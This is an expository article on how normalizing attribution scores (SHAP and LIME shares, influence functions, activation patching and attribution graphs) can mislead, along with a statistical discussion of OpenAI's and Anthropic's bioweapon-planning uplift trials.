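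A feature's share also depends on the other features in the model. Suppose postcode moves a model's credit score by 15 points on average, out of a total of 50 from all features. The lender then adds a record of past defaults, unrelated to postcode, that moves the score by another 100 points. Postcode's share falls from 30% to 10%, yet it still moves the score by 15 points. If a regulator capped postcode's share of influence, a lender could meet the cap by adding a strong feature without changing how the model uses postcode. Those 15 points could matter less if people now use the score differently, since past defaults might settle most cases, but the lower share doesn't establish that.

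The way an auditor groups features has a similar effect. Software often splits a category such as occupation into one yes-or-no column for each value, and each column gets its own attribution. Occupation may rank first as a single feature, but its columns may each rank lower when it is split into 15. The columns' attributions can also have opposite signs, so adding up their absolute values can give a different total from treating occupation as one feature.

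### What else the percentage leaves out

The raw values may be in units that readers do not expect, because software often reports attributions for classifiers in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A feature that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.6%. Auditors who want to describe the effect on applicants have to calculate attributions for probabilities directly or convert the log-odds values case by case.

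An input's percentage share is its portion of the total attribution with signs ignored, not its portion of the decision. Suppose an applicant's attributions are +10 points for income, −8 for debt and +1 for postcode, so the prediction is 3 points above average. Income's share is 10/19, or 53%, but income did not contribute 53% of those 3 points. It added 10 points, and debt offset 8 of them.

Taking absolute values also removes the direction of the effect, so a reader who learns that age has a 30% share cannot tell whether older applicants do better or worse. There may be no single answer, because one feature can have more SHAP importance than another and yet have no overall direction, as Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table*. In their example, the output depends on the square of the more important feature, so high and low values push it the same way.

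Kim and colleagues propose replacing the usual ranking with a fuller table. They first select the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, and then fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output from those features. For each feature the table gives:

- its mean absolute SHAP value and rank
- its regression coefficient, whose sign shows the direction
- a standard error, confidence interval and p-value for the coefficient

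The regression's fidelity and stability apply to the whole table. Fidelity is the proportion of the variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces. Low fidelity means that a straight line describes the model badly and that the signs of the coefficients may mean little. Kim and colleagues measure stability by resampling the data many times and checking how much the coefficients change. The confidence intervals may be too narrow because they don't account for SHAP having picked the features beforehand.

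The table would add a good deal of information to a list of percentages, but its coefficients are also relative. The regression divides the output and each feature by their standard deviations, so the two credit models above would have identical coefficients. Only the SHAP column, which is not normalized, would show that one model's effects are 75 times larger than the other's.

Attributions can be uncertain even for a single prediction by a fixed model. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant whom a model rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP gives credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. A second run, with a different random sample of background data, gives savings, checking account status and credit history. The applicant might reasonably act on either list.

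To see how often the ranking changes between runs, Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each of four datasets, with 100 background cases per run. The ranking was least stable for a neural network trained on data from 45,000 borrowers, where the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, the leading feature stayed the same about 96–97% of the time. Hwang and colleagues suggest that when several features have similar scores, a small shift is enough to change their order. A report that printed shares of 21%, 20% and 19% without a margin of error would imply an order that another run might reverse.

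### SHAP and LIME after rounding people's ages

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, November 2026) describes the opposite pattern, in which the scores change but the ranking stays the same. Patel trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without retraining the model, Patel then replaced each age in its input with the midpoint of an age group, a routine data preparation step called discretization. There were 3, 5 or 10 groups, which either spanned equal numbers of years or held roughly equal numbers of people. With three groups of equal width, everyone under about 41 was entered as 29.

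Patel used SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people. LIME makes altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. Both methods involve random sampling, so their scores change slightly from run to run. Patel measured this noise by running each method repeatedly on the original ages, then compared it with the change in age's score after rounding the ages.

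| Age groups | Median change in SHAP value, percentage points | As a multiple of SHAP's noise | LIME's change as a multiple of its noise | Rank correlation, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 2.15 | 59 | 3.2 | 0.979 |
| 5, equal width | 0.33 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 0.993 |
| 10, equal width | 0.12 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 1.000 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.62 | 17 | 1.2 | 0.993 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.36 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.993 |
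| 10, equal numbers | 0.09 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1.000 |

The figure of 59 is itself a relative measure, and its baseline is very small. SHAP's noise was about 0.04 percentage points, so the change was a little over 2 percentage points of predicted probability. That could matter for someone near a cut-off but would be trivial for most other people. The change was larger relative to the other attributions, as age's share of the total moved by about 5 percentage points.

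Rounding barely changed the rankings. The median rank correlation was never below 0.979 for either method, where 1 means that the features stay in the same order. The median overlap between the top three features before and after rounding was complete, and the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Rounding would have changed the answer for someone trying to establish how much a person's age had counted, but not for someone who wanted a shortlist of features.

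Patel notes that, for SHAP, explaining the model after rounding is mathematically identical to explaining the original model for a person with the rounded age, against a background of people with rounded ages. Some of the movement is therefore a correct response to a different input. The experiment also covers only one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so the multiples in the table should not be applied to other cases.

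SHAP and LIME had to be compared using shares because SHAP's scores were in units of probability and LIME's were slopes, so subtracting one from the other would have been meaningless. After normalization, SHAP's score for age moved 3 to 14 times as far as LIME's. Patel warns that normalization makes the two comparable but not equivalent. SHAP values must add up to the prediction minus the average, so any change in the prediction must appear in them, while LIME's slopes have no such constraint. In one case, with three groups of equal numbers, LIME's change was slightly above its noise in raw units but slightly below it after normalization.

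Patel's findings conflict less with those of Hwang and colleagues than they appear to. Patel compared changes with the noise between runs, while Hwang and colleagues compared them with the differences between randomly generated sets of attributions, which are much larger. On one dataset, Hwang and colleagues counted average distances of up to 0.051 in probability as small. They would probably have counted a change of 0.0215 in one feature as small too, though Patel could describe it as 59 times the noise.

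### The choice of baseline

Every attribution compares an input with a baseline, which is a reference input or a set of background cases. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show that the choice of baseline can change a feature's contribution. They simulated an outcome that was the sum of several terms, one of them a feature X₂ with an average value of 2. When X₂ equals 2, its contribution is 2 against a baseline of zero and 0 against a baseline at the average. Both answers are correct, because the zero baseline represents an imaginary case that lacks X₂, while the average represents a typical one. X₂ may therefore rank first among the features with the zero baseline, but it will rank last with the average baseline.

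Koenen and Wright also trained neural networks on simulated data and compared the attributions with the true effects. With standardized inputs, most methods that split a prediction into contributions tracked the true effects closely, apart from differences in scale and starting point. They conclude that different baselines cause most of the well-known disagreement between attribution methods. Converting the scores to shares doesn't remove this disagreement, because dividing by a total corrects for a difference in scale common to all features, but changing the baseline shifts each feature's score by a different amount.

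Tabular data rarely has an obvious neutral baseline, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out. For example, no postcode value represents the absence of a postcode. An auditor could compare a refused applicant with the average applicant or with the average approved applicant, and postcode would get a different contribution each time. The choice does not always matter much. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) found that a background of zeros and a background of averages very often performed about equally well.

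Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for reports of this kind. It requires authors to state which output they are explaining (such as a probability or log-odds), which baseline they used, and whether they took absolute values or normalized the scores. These requirements would have prevented several of the misreadings above. However, the checklist doesn't require the total before normalization, which readers would need to tell the two lenders' models apart.

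### Where raw scores mislead

Raw scores can also be the wrong choice. The best evidence for this concerns tests of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model relies on. A common test removes words from a text one at a time, starting with the word the explanation ranks highest, and records how far the model's output falls from its original level. The average fall over all the steps is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), and a higher AOPC is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation.

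*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem with two simple models. Each computes a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The first model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Here the weights are the true attributions, so an explanation that reports them is perfect. Removing the inputs one by one, in order, reduces the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.9. Both explanations are perfect, but the second gets a higher score only because its model concentrates on fewer inputs.

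Real language models differ in the same way. On a set of short reviews, Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal and found that the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Their remedy uses each model's lowest and highest achievable scores on the same input:

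normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Both of the perfect explanations above then score 1.

Edin and colleagues tested normalization on twelve language models and eight attribution methods, and found that it often changed how the models ranked. On one set of news articles, the correlation between the models' rankings before and after normalization was only 0.25, where 1 would mean no change. The ranking of attribution methods within a single model hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.81 on every dataset. Scores therefore need to be normalized before comparing models, though this is mostly unnecessary when choosing a method to explain a single model. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared raw scores between models, and they argue that those studies' conclusions may need to be re-examined.

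Unlike a share of influence, this normalized score measures the quality of the explanation. A raw AOPC score also depends on how the model uses its inputs, and dividing by the achievable range removes that dependence. Reports should still publish the range's two limits with the corrected score, so that readers can see when the range is very small. If a model's output barely changes whichever words are missing, the range might run from 0.010 to 0.012, and the formula would stretch that difference over the whole scale from 0 to 1.

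Shares of influence are also useful when models have outputs in different units. In *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems*, Ombiro and Shibwabo (2026) compared seven types of model that detect shade on solar panels to see whether the models relied on the same electrical signals. Some of the SHAP values were in log-odds and others in probabilities, so the researchers divided each model's values by their total. The raw values would have shown mainly which models used the larger unit.

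*Outraged AI* (2025) uses shares to study how language models weigh unfairness, cost and emotion when they decide whether to punish someone. Its authors trained a separate classifier on the decisions of each group they compared, then divided the SHAP values for each decision by the sum of their absolute values. The resulting shares suit claims about priorities, such as whether emotion counts for more than cost. But if one group has a larger share for emotion, the shares cannot show whether it responds more strongly to emotion or less strongly to everything else.

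Some normalization preserves the total attribution. To save time, researchers often calculate one SHAP value for a whole stretch of a time series and then give that value to every moment in it, which counts it many times over. Papadeas and colleagues instead divide the value by the length of the stretch, so the values for the individual moments still add up to the original total. This improved their evaluation scores in the vast majority of cases.

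### Which figure an audit needs

Percentage shares are enough for deciding which inputs to examine more closely, or for checking whether two models with different kinds of output rely on the same inputs. They are also a reasonable guide when a lender ranks applicants and approves a fixed proportion, because the size of the scores then doesn't affect who is approved as long as the order stays the same. In each case the auditor should repeat the calculation and report how much the shares vary.

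Percentage shares can't show whether a new version of a model relies less on postcode than the old one did. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) notes that the total of the attributions varies between models, as does the part contributed by any group of features. If postcode's share falls from 30% to 20%, postcode might matter less or something else might matter more. To tell which, the auditor has to compare raw effects in the same units and against the same background data. *Shapley in Context* (2026) argues, however, that raw Shapley values can be used to compare one feature's importance in two models, but not to compare the importance of gross margin in a model of Amazon with that of earnings in a model of Tesla.

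To find out how many people postcode affects, or whether the effect is large enough to justify a change, the auditor needs the lender's cut-off and the amount by which postcode raises or lowers each applicant's probability of approval. Even accurate Shapley values may not answer these questions. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which a feature that matters to the prediction gets a score of exactly zero while irrelevant features get nonzero scores. A more direct check is to change applicants' postcodes, run the model again and count how many decisions change.

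That count describes the current model. If the lender removed postcode and trained a new model, features correlated with postcode, such as income, could have much of the influence that postcode had. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading any attribution as a causal effect without further assumptions about how the data arose. To find out what removing postcode would do, the lender would have to train the second model and compare whom each one approves.

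## Scaled measures of influence for training examples and internal features

A lender can measure the effect of removing postcode by training one more model. Measuring the effect of every training example this way would take one retraining per example, which is impractical for a model trained on billions of words. Influence functions estimate these effects without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning, including to debug models and find errors in datasets.

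Raw influence scores are absolute measures, but researchers now usually divide them by another quantity before ranking training examples. Researchers who study the internal parts of models do much the same with activation patching and attribution graphs. Each method divides by a different quantity, so a high score means something different in each.

### What a raw influence score measures

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. For a model that outputs probabilities, the loss on an example is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, write the influence of training example i on a test case as

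Iᵢ = g_test · H⁻¹gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, which lists how fast the loss on that example changes with each parameter, and g_test is the gradient for the test case. H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final parameter values. Multiplying gᵢ by the inverse of H gives how far the parameters would move if the example had more weight, and they move farther in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying the result by g_test gives the effect of that move on the test loss. A positive score means more weight on the example would lower the test loss.

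Removing one of n examples reduces its weight by 1/n, so the formula predicts that the test loss will rise by Iᵢ/n. With 50,000 training examples, a score of 500 predicts a rise of 0.01, which would lower the model's probability for the right answer from 90% to about 89%.

That prediction depends on assumptions that neural networks usually violate, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*. The formula requires that training stopped at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train networks that far, and the standard mathematical fixes change what the score estimates. Even an exact calculation of the effect of removing one example would be highly sensitive to randomness in retraining and could miss the effects of groups of examples. If fifty documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing.

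### Dividing by an example's effect on the whole model

Raw influence scores tend to be higher for unusual examples. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the most common reason for a large gradient is that the model gets the example wrong or is unsure of it. Training on a mislabelled image changes the parameters a lot, which shifts predictions on inputs of all kinds, so the image can rank first for many test images that have nothing in common with it.

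Barshan and colleagues correct for this by asking which example would change the test loss most if every example could move the parameters only by the same small distance, δ. The parameters move in proportion to the change in an example's weight, so the largest change allowed for example i is δ/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖, where the vertical bars denote length. Multiplying this by the influence, and dropping δ because it is the same for all examples, gives the relative influence:

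Iᵢ / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖.

A second version divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself. It limits how much the model's losses change rather than how far its parameters move.

The first version keeps only the direction of an example's effect. Suppose that the test gradient has length 1 and that an outlier would move the parameters by 10 units, in a direction whose cosine with the test gradient is 0.3, where 1 means perfect alignment. An ordinary example would move them by 1 unit with a cosine of 0.9. The raw score is the distance times the cosine, which gives 3 for the outlier and 0.9 for the ordinary example. The relative score is the cosine alone, so it ranks the ordinary example first.

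RelatIF divides each score by a different number, so it can change the ranking. A credit audit's percentage shares never change the ranking, because every score is divided by the same total. The z-scores in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which give each example's distance from the average score in standard deviations, also keep the ranking the same.

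Barshan and colleagues compared relative scores with raw influence scores on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Across 10,000 test images, raw scores identified only 2,704 different training images as the most influential, and the model gave those images' labels an average probability of 17%. The two relative scores identified 8,582 and 8,776 different images, with average probabilities of 93% and 94%. In another experiment, a network correctly classified the surname Vasyukov as Russian. The training examples with the highest raw scores were Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese, such as Jugai and Bakai. Those with the highest relative scores were names like Gasyukov and Haryukov.

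These examples look like better explanations, though Barshan and colleagues did not run a user study to check. They did measure the absolute effect. For each of 100 test images, they removed the top-ranked training image, retrained the digit classifier and recorded what changed.

| How they chose the training image | Rise in loss on the test image | Change in parameters | Change in loss over the training set |
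|---|---|---|---|
| Raw influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence, first version | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Relative influence, second version | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The images picked by the relative scores had about 80% as much effect on the test case and about a tenth as much on everything else. The gap in the first column is no larger than its standard errors, which are between 0.0023 and 0.0028. All the effects in that column are small, and a rise of 0.0106 takes a probability of 90% to about 89%. Even the "most influential" image therefore hardly changed the prediction, which isn't obvious under either score to a user who sees only the image.

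Someone cleaning a dataset is looking for outliers, which RelatIF pushes down the list. Barshan and colleagues acknowledge that a data scientist whose data contains spurious examples may want to see both rankings. The survey also cautions that gradient size matters, although existing estimators often overemphasize it, and that RelatIF's evaluation used only very small networks or the last layer of larger ones.

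### Scaling in language models

Cosine scores have become common in work on language models. Sindlinger and colleagues scale their influence scores to unit length so that outliers with large gradients do not dominate. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses cosines to keep long answers from dominating. *Influcoder* (2026) uses the same measure.

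The outlier problem is worse in language models because a document's gradient is the sum of the gradients for all its tokens, the words and word fragments the model predicts one at a time. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) notes that a few tokens with large gradients can dominate that sum. To reduce this effect, the paper divides each document's influence score by the document's influence on itself.

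It is less clear whether scaling improves the results. *CompassPlay* (2026) compared the unscaled score with the cosine while training a model on problems chosen by how well their gradients matched a reference gradient. The unscaled score did better early in training, but by the end the cosine had higher accuracy, with 58.3% against 56.0% on familiar kinds of problem and 48.1% against 45.2% on unfamiliar ones. The comparison used one run of each.

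Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested attribution methods by fine-tuning a language model on invented facts, so only the documents that stated a fact could have taught it to the model. For a fact stated in N documents, they counted how many of those documents were among the N that a method ranked highest. On one of their two tasks, methods that used raw gradients, cosines and unit-length scores all found less than 35% of the right documents.

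Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the loss. The usual loss gives each token a gradient proportional to 1 − p, so a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence counts a fiftieth as much as one it predicts with 50% confidence, other things being equal. Once the model has learned a fact, the tokens that state it have almost no weight. Yu and colleagues used a loss without the 1 − p factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test with 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and many distracting documents, the two changes together raised the share of right documents that the raw-gradient method found from 1% to 100%. Either change alone raised it only to 30% or 35%.

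This helps explain why scaling whole documents may not be enough. A cosine corrects for the length of a document's gradient after the tokens' gradients have been added up, but by then the uncertain tokens have already determined its direction.

Evidence on whether the methods work is also mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed relatively poorly on a range of tasks. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

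An auditor can rank documents by cosine similarity to decide which to read first. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses gradient alignment in this way to trace a loss of safety back to training data. But a document can have a high cosine and almost no effect on the model, so the scores can't show how much safer the model would become without the top thousand documents. Sindlinger and colleagues mention another application, in which developers use influence scores to pay the owners of training data. If those scores were cosines, the owner of a document that hardly changed the model could earn as much as the owner of one that changed it a great deal.

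### Activation patching and the restored fraction

Activation patching tests which internal parts of a model produce an answer. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and on a corrupted one, such as "The capital of Italy is", and stores the activations, the numbers each part of the model computes. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one component's activations with those from the clean run. If the answer moves back towards Paris, the component carries information that affects the answer.

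The usual outcome is a difference in logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. The logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) uses the standard formula for the fraction that a patch restores:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

The table shows two cases in which a patch restores 80%. The probabilities assume that only the two answers are possible.

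| | Gap of 5 logits | Gap of 0.1 logits |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | −2.5 (8% for Paris) | −0.05 (48.8%) |
| Patched run | 1.5 (82%) | 0.03 (50.7%) |
| Clean run | 2.5 (92%) | 0.05 (51.2%) |
| Logits restored | 4 | 0.08 |
| Fraction restored | 80% | 80% |

In the first case, the component nearly determines the answer. In the second, the model's outputs for the two prompts barely differ, so there is little behaviour to explain.

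Small gaps also make the restored fraction unstable. If a side effect of the patch adds 0.05 logits, the fraction rises from 80% to 81% when the gap is 5 logits, but from 80% to 130% when the gap is 0.1. A few prompts with small gaps can distort an average. Suppose a patch restores 4 of 5 logits (80%) on one prompt, and on another, with a gap of 0.1, it moves the output 0.1 logits the wrong way (−100%). The two percentages average −10%, although the patch restored 3.9 of the 5.1 logits in total, or 76%.

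Researchers handle the problem of dividing by a small gap in several ways. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* discards pairs of prompts with small gaps, which in one test left 229 of 256. The average then describes only prompts on which the corruption made a clear difference. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) replaces a gap of exactly zero with 1, which prevents division by zero but leaves a gap of 0.001 unchanged. It also divides by the gap's absolute value, so that making a wrong answer more wrong never raises the score. On prompts where the clean run does worse than the corrupted one, a complete restoration therefore scores −1 instead of 1. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) doesn't divide by the gap and instead reports the average absolute change in the logit.

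Unlike shares of influence, restored fractions need not add up to 100%. Suppose either of two components can produce the right answer alone. Patching either one into the corrupted run restores 100%, for a total of 200%. Patching the corrupted version of either one into the clean run loses nothing, because the other component still works. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the first direction tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour and the second tests whether it is necessary.

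Measured influence also depends on the scale of the outcome. That guide recommends including a measure such as the logit difference, because most effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two scales on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. Probability gave more weight to the last token of a question's subject. With one method of corrupting the prompt, the ratio measuring that weight was 4.33 in probabilities and 1.22 in logit differences.

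The fraction helps compare a component's role across prompts whose gaps are all large but differ in size. Readers who also know the average gap and the number of discarded prompts can estimate how much the component changes the output.

### Attribution graphs

Patching tests one component at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a method from the AI company Anthropic that maps many at once. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of some layers in a language model using internal features, which are patterns of activity that people can often interpret. For a given prompt, they draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens and the candidate outputs. The graph also has error nodes for the part of the model's activity that the second network fails to reproduce.

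An edge between two nodes gives the direct effect of one on the other. The edges into a feature add up to its activation before a threshold is applied, so the raw weights are absolute measures. But one feature's activation may be on a different scale from another's, and a graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore convert the weights to shares and prune the graph:

1. They replace each edge weight with its absolute value.
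2. They divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1.
3. They multiply the shares along every path from a node to the output and add up the paths, which gives the node's influence. If there are several candidate outputs, they weight each by its probability.
4. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest until these account for 80% of the sum of all the nodes' scores.
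5. They prune the remaining edges in a similar way, keeping about 98% of the influence that is left.

Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep graphs readable. The default settings typically remove about 90% of nodes.

These shares, like those in a credit audit, omit the sign and size of each effect. If a feature receives +6 from one node and −5.9 from another, each node has a share of about 50%, although their combined effect is only +0.1.

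A small invented graph shows how error nodes enter the calculation. The output gets 0.5 of its input from feature A, 0.3 from feature B and 0.2 from an error node. Feature A gets 0.6 from a word in the prompt and 0.4 from a second error node. Feature B gets 0.9 from the word and 0.1 from a third error node. The word's influence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57, and the error nodes' combined influence is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.43. Error nodes have no inputs, so nobody can trace that 43% of the influence further back.

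The 80% in step 4 is a share of the nodes' total score, not of the output. The scores in this example sum to 1.8, because influence that passes from the word through feature A counts at both nodes. Under the published pseudocode, the threshold would keep the word and the two features and remove all three error nodes. The remaining graph would look like a complete explanation, even though 43% of the influence came from unexplained activity.

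Ameisen and colleagues publish two scores that guard against this misreading. When they score a pruned graph, they count the pruned nodes as errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt, which is 0.57 in the example before pruning. The completeness score gives partial credit, based on how much of each important node's direct input comes from something other than an error node. In the example it is 0.76. On a real prompt, graphs from two versions of the method had almost the same completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

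For another prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, they report how completeness falls as they prune more heavily.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Error nodes sometimes hide everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where a model's refusal of a disguised request for malware came from, because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The scores also leave out whatever influences the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, because the method holds those patterns fixed. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model picked option B because something had marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

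Influence scores are better evidence of which features matter than of how much they matter. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both the original model and its substitute, the directions of the resulting changes gradually diverged from layer to layer, and their sizes could differ drastically. An auditor who needs the size of an effect should change the feature in the original model and measure the change in the output's logits. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* supports both the graphs and these interventions.

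### Normalizing noisy scores

Many attributions come from random samples, so they are noisy, and normalizing each noisy estimate introduces a bias. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict attributions from noisy estimates that take little compute. They show that noise does little harm if the errors average to zero, because the network learns the average. A bias doesn't average out, so the network learns the wrong values.

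The approach worked well for Shapley values but badly at first for LIME and for Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but give every set of inputs equal weight. LIME and Banzhaf attributions are very small for most images and large for a few. The network reduced its total error by predicting the few large ones accurately and roughly zero for the rest, so it often ranked the inputs incorrectly. Covert and colleagues then scaled each set of estimates to length 1. For Banzhaf values, this made the network's predictions correlate better with the true values than the noisy estimates did, although the predictions had a higher squared error. The improvement for LIME was modest.

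The bias arises because the divisor comes from the same noisy estimate as the scores. Suppose one input has a true attribution of 1 and another has 0, and noise adds 1 to the second input's score in half of the runs and subtracts 1 in the other half. The raw scores average to the correct values, 1 and 0. But in every run the two scores have the same absolute value, so each input's share of influence is 50%. Averaging the shares over a thousand runs still gives 50% to an input that has no effect. Averaging the raw scores before dividing gives shares close to the correct 100% and 0%. Covert and colleagues had only one noisy estimate for each image, but an auditor who can do several runs should average the raw scores before normalizing.

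## The weapons-planning trials of OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025

An uplift ratio is also noisy because it divides by the average score of a control group that may have only eight or ten members. OpenAI avoided this problem by reporting results in points in a trial, published in January 2024, of whether a language model helps people plan a biological attack. Anthropic ran smaller trials of the same kind in 2025 and compared the results with thresholds stated mainly as ratios. Both companies withheld most details of the tasks and grading, so outsiders can examine only the designs and the scores.

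### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version, which sometimes refused. Everyone attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours.

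Specialists from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. They scored accuracy, completeness and innovation from 1 to 10, and an accuracy score of 10 meant the participant had completed the task successfully. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more for accuracy than those without it, and students averaged 0.25 points more. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

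A difference in points suits this scale better than a ratio because the lowest score is 1 rather than 0. Suppose a group averages 2 without a model and 4 with it, a ratio of 2. If the graders had numbered the same scale from 0 to 9, the averages would have been 1 and 3, and the ratio would have been 3, but the difference would still have been 2 points.

A gain of 0.88 points, about a tenth of the scale's range, could mean that every expert improved slightly or that a few improved a lot. For each task, OpenAI therefore also counted the participants who scored at least 8 for accuracy, its chosen threshold for increased concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

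### Marcus's criticism

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong statistical test. OpenAI tested each measure separately for each task and group of participants, then applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cut-off for significance by the number of tests. Ten tests, for example, would lower the cut-off to 0.5%. Marcus said that this correction is for researchers who search through many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate.

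OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It warns that such tests are designed to limit false alarms, although missing a real danger could be much worse. It also says that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects, so the lack of a significant difference was weak evidence of safety. But a significant difference would not have shown that the gain was large enough to matter, and OpenAI says it does not know what size of gain would be dangerous. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that "at most a mild uplift" might overstate the results.

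Marcus then restated one result as a ratio, writing that experts might be "four times more likely to succeed" with GPT-4. On one of the five tasks, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, a difference of 12 percentage points. A second high scorer in the control group would have halved the ratio to 2. If the same five people would have scored highly with or without GPT-4, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. A score of 8 is also below the 10 that OpenAI defined as success.

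Marcus adds that on each of the five tasks, more experts passed the threshold with GPT-4 than without it, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if each task were a coin toss. But the same 50 experts did every task, so a few unusually able people in one group could have raised its results on all five. Marcus's stronger argument is that even a small effect matters if one malicious expert could release a pathogen as deadly as Covid-19.

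### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Its *System Card* (2025) for the two models reports their safety tests, including a trial in which participants drafted a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8–10 people, who had up to two days. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps.

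Anthropic had reported a similar trial in the system card for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one set of outside participants and one set of its own employees. The table compares the results. Anthropic did not publish the differences, which are calculated here by subtraction.

| Model and participants | Control score | Score with the model | Difference, points | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
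| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 26 | about 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 30 | about 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 17 | 1.70 |
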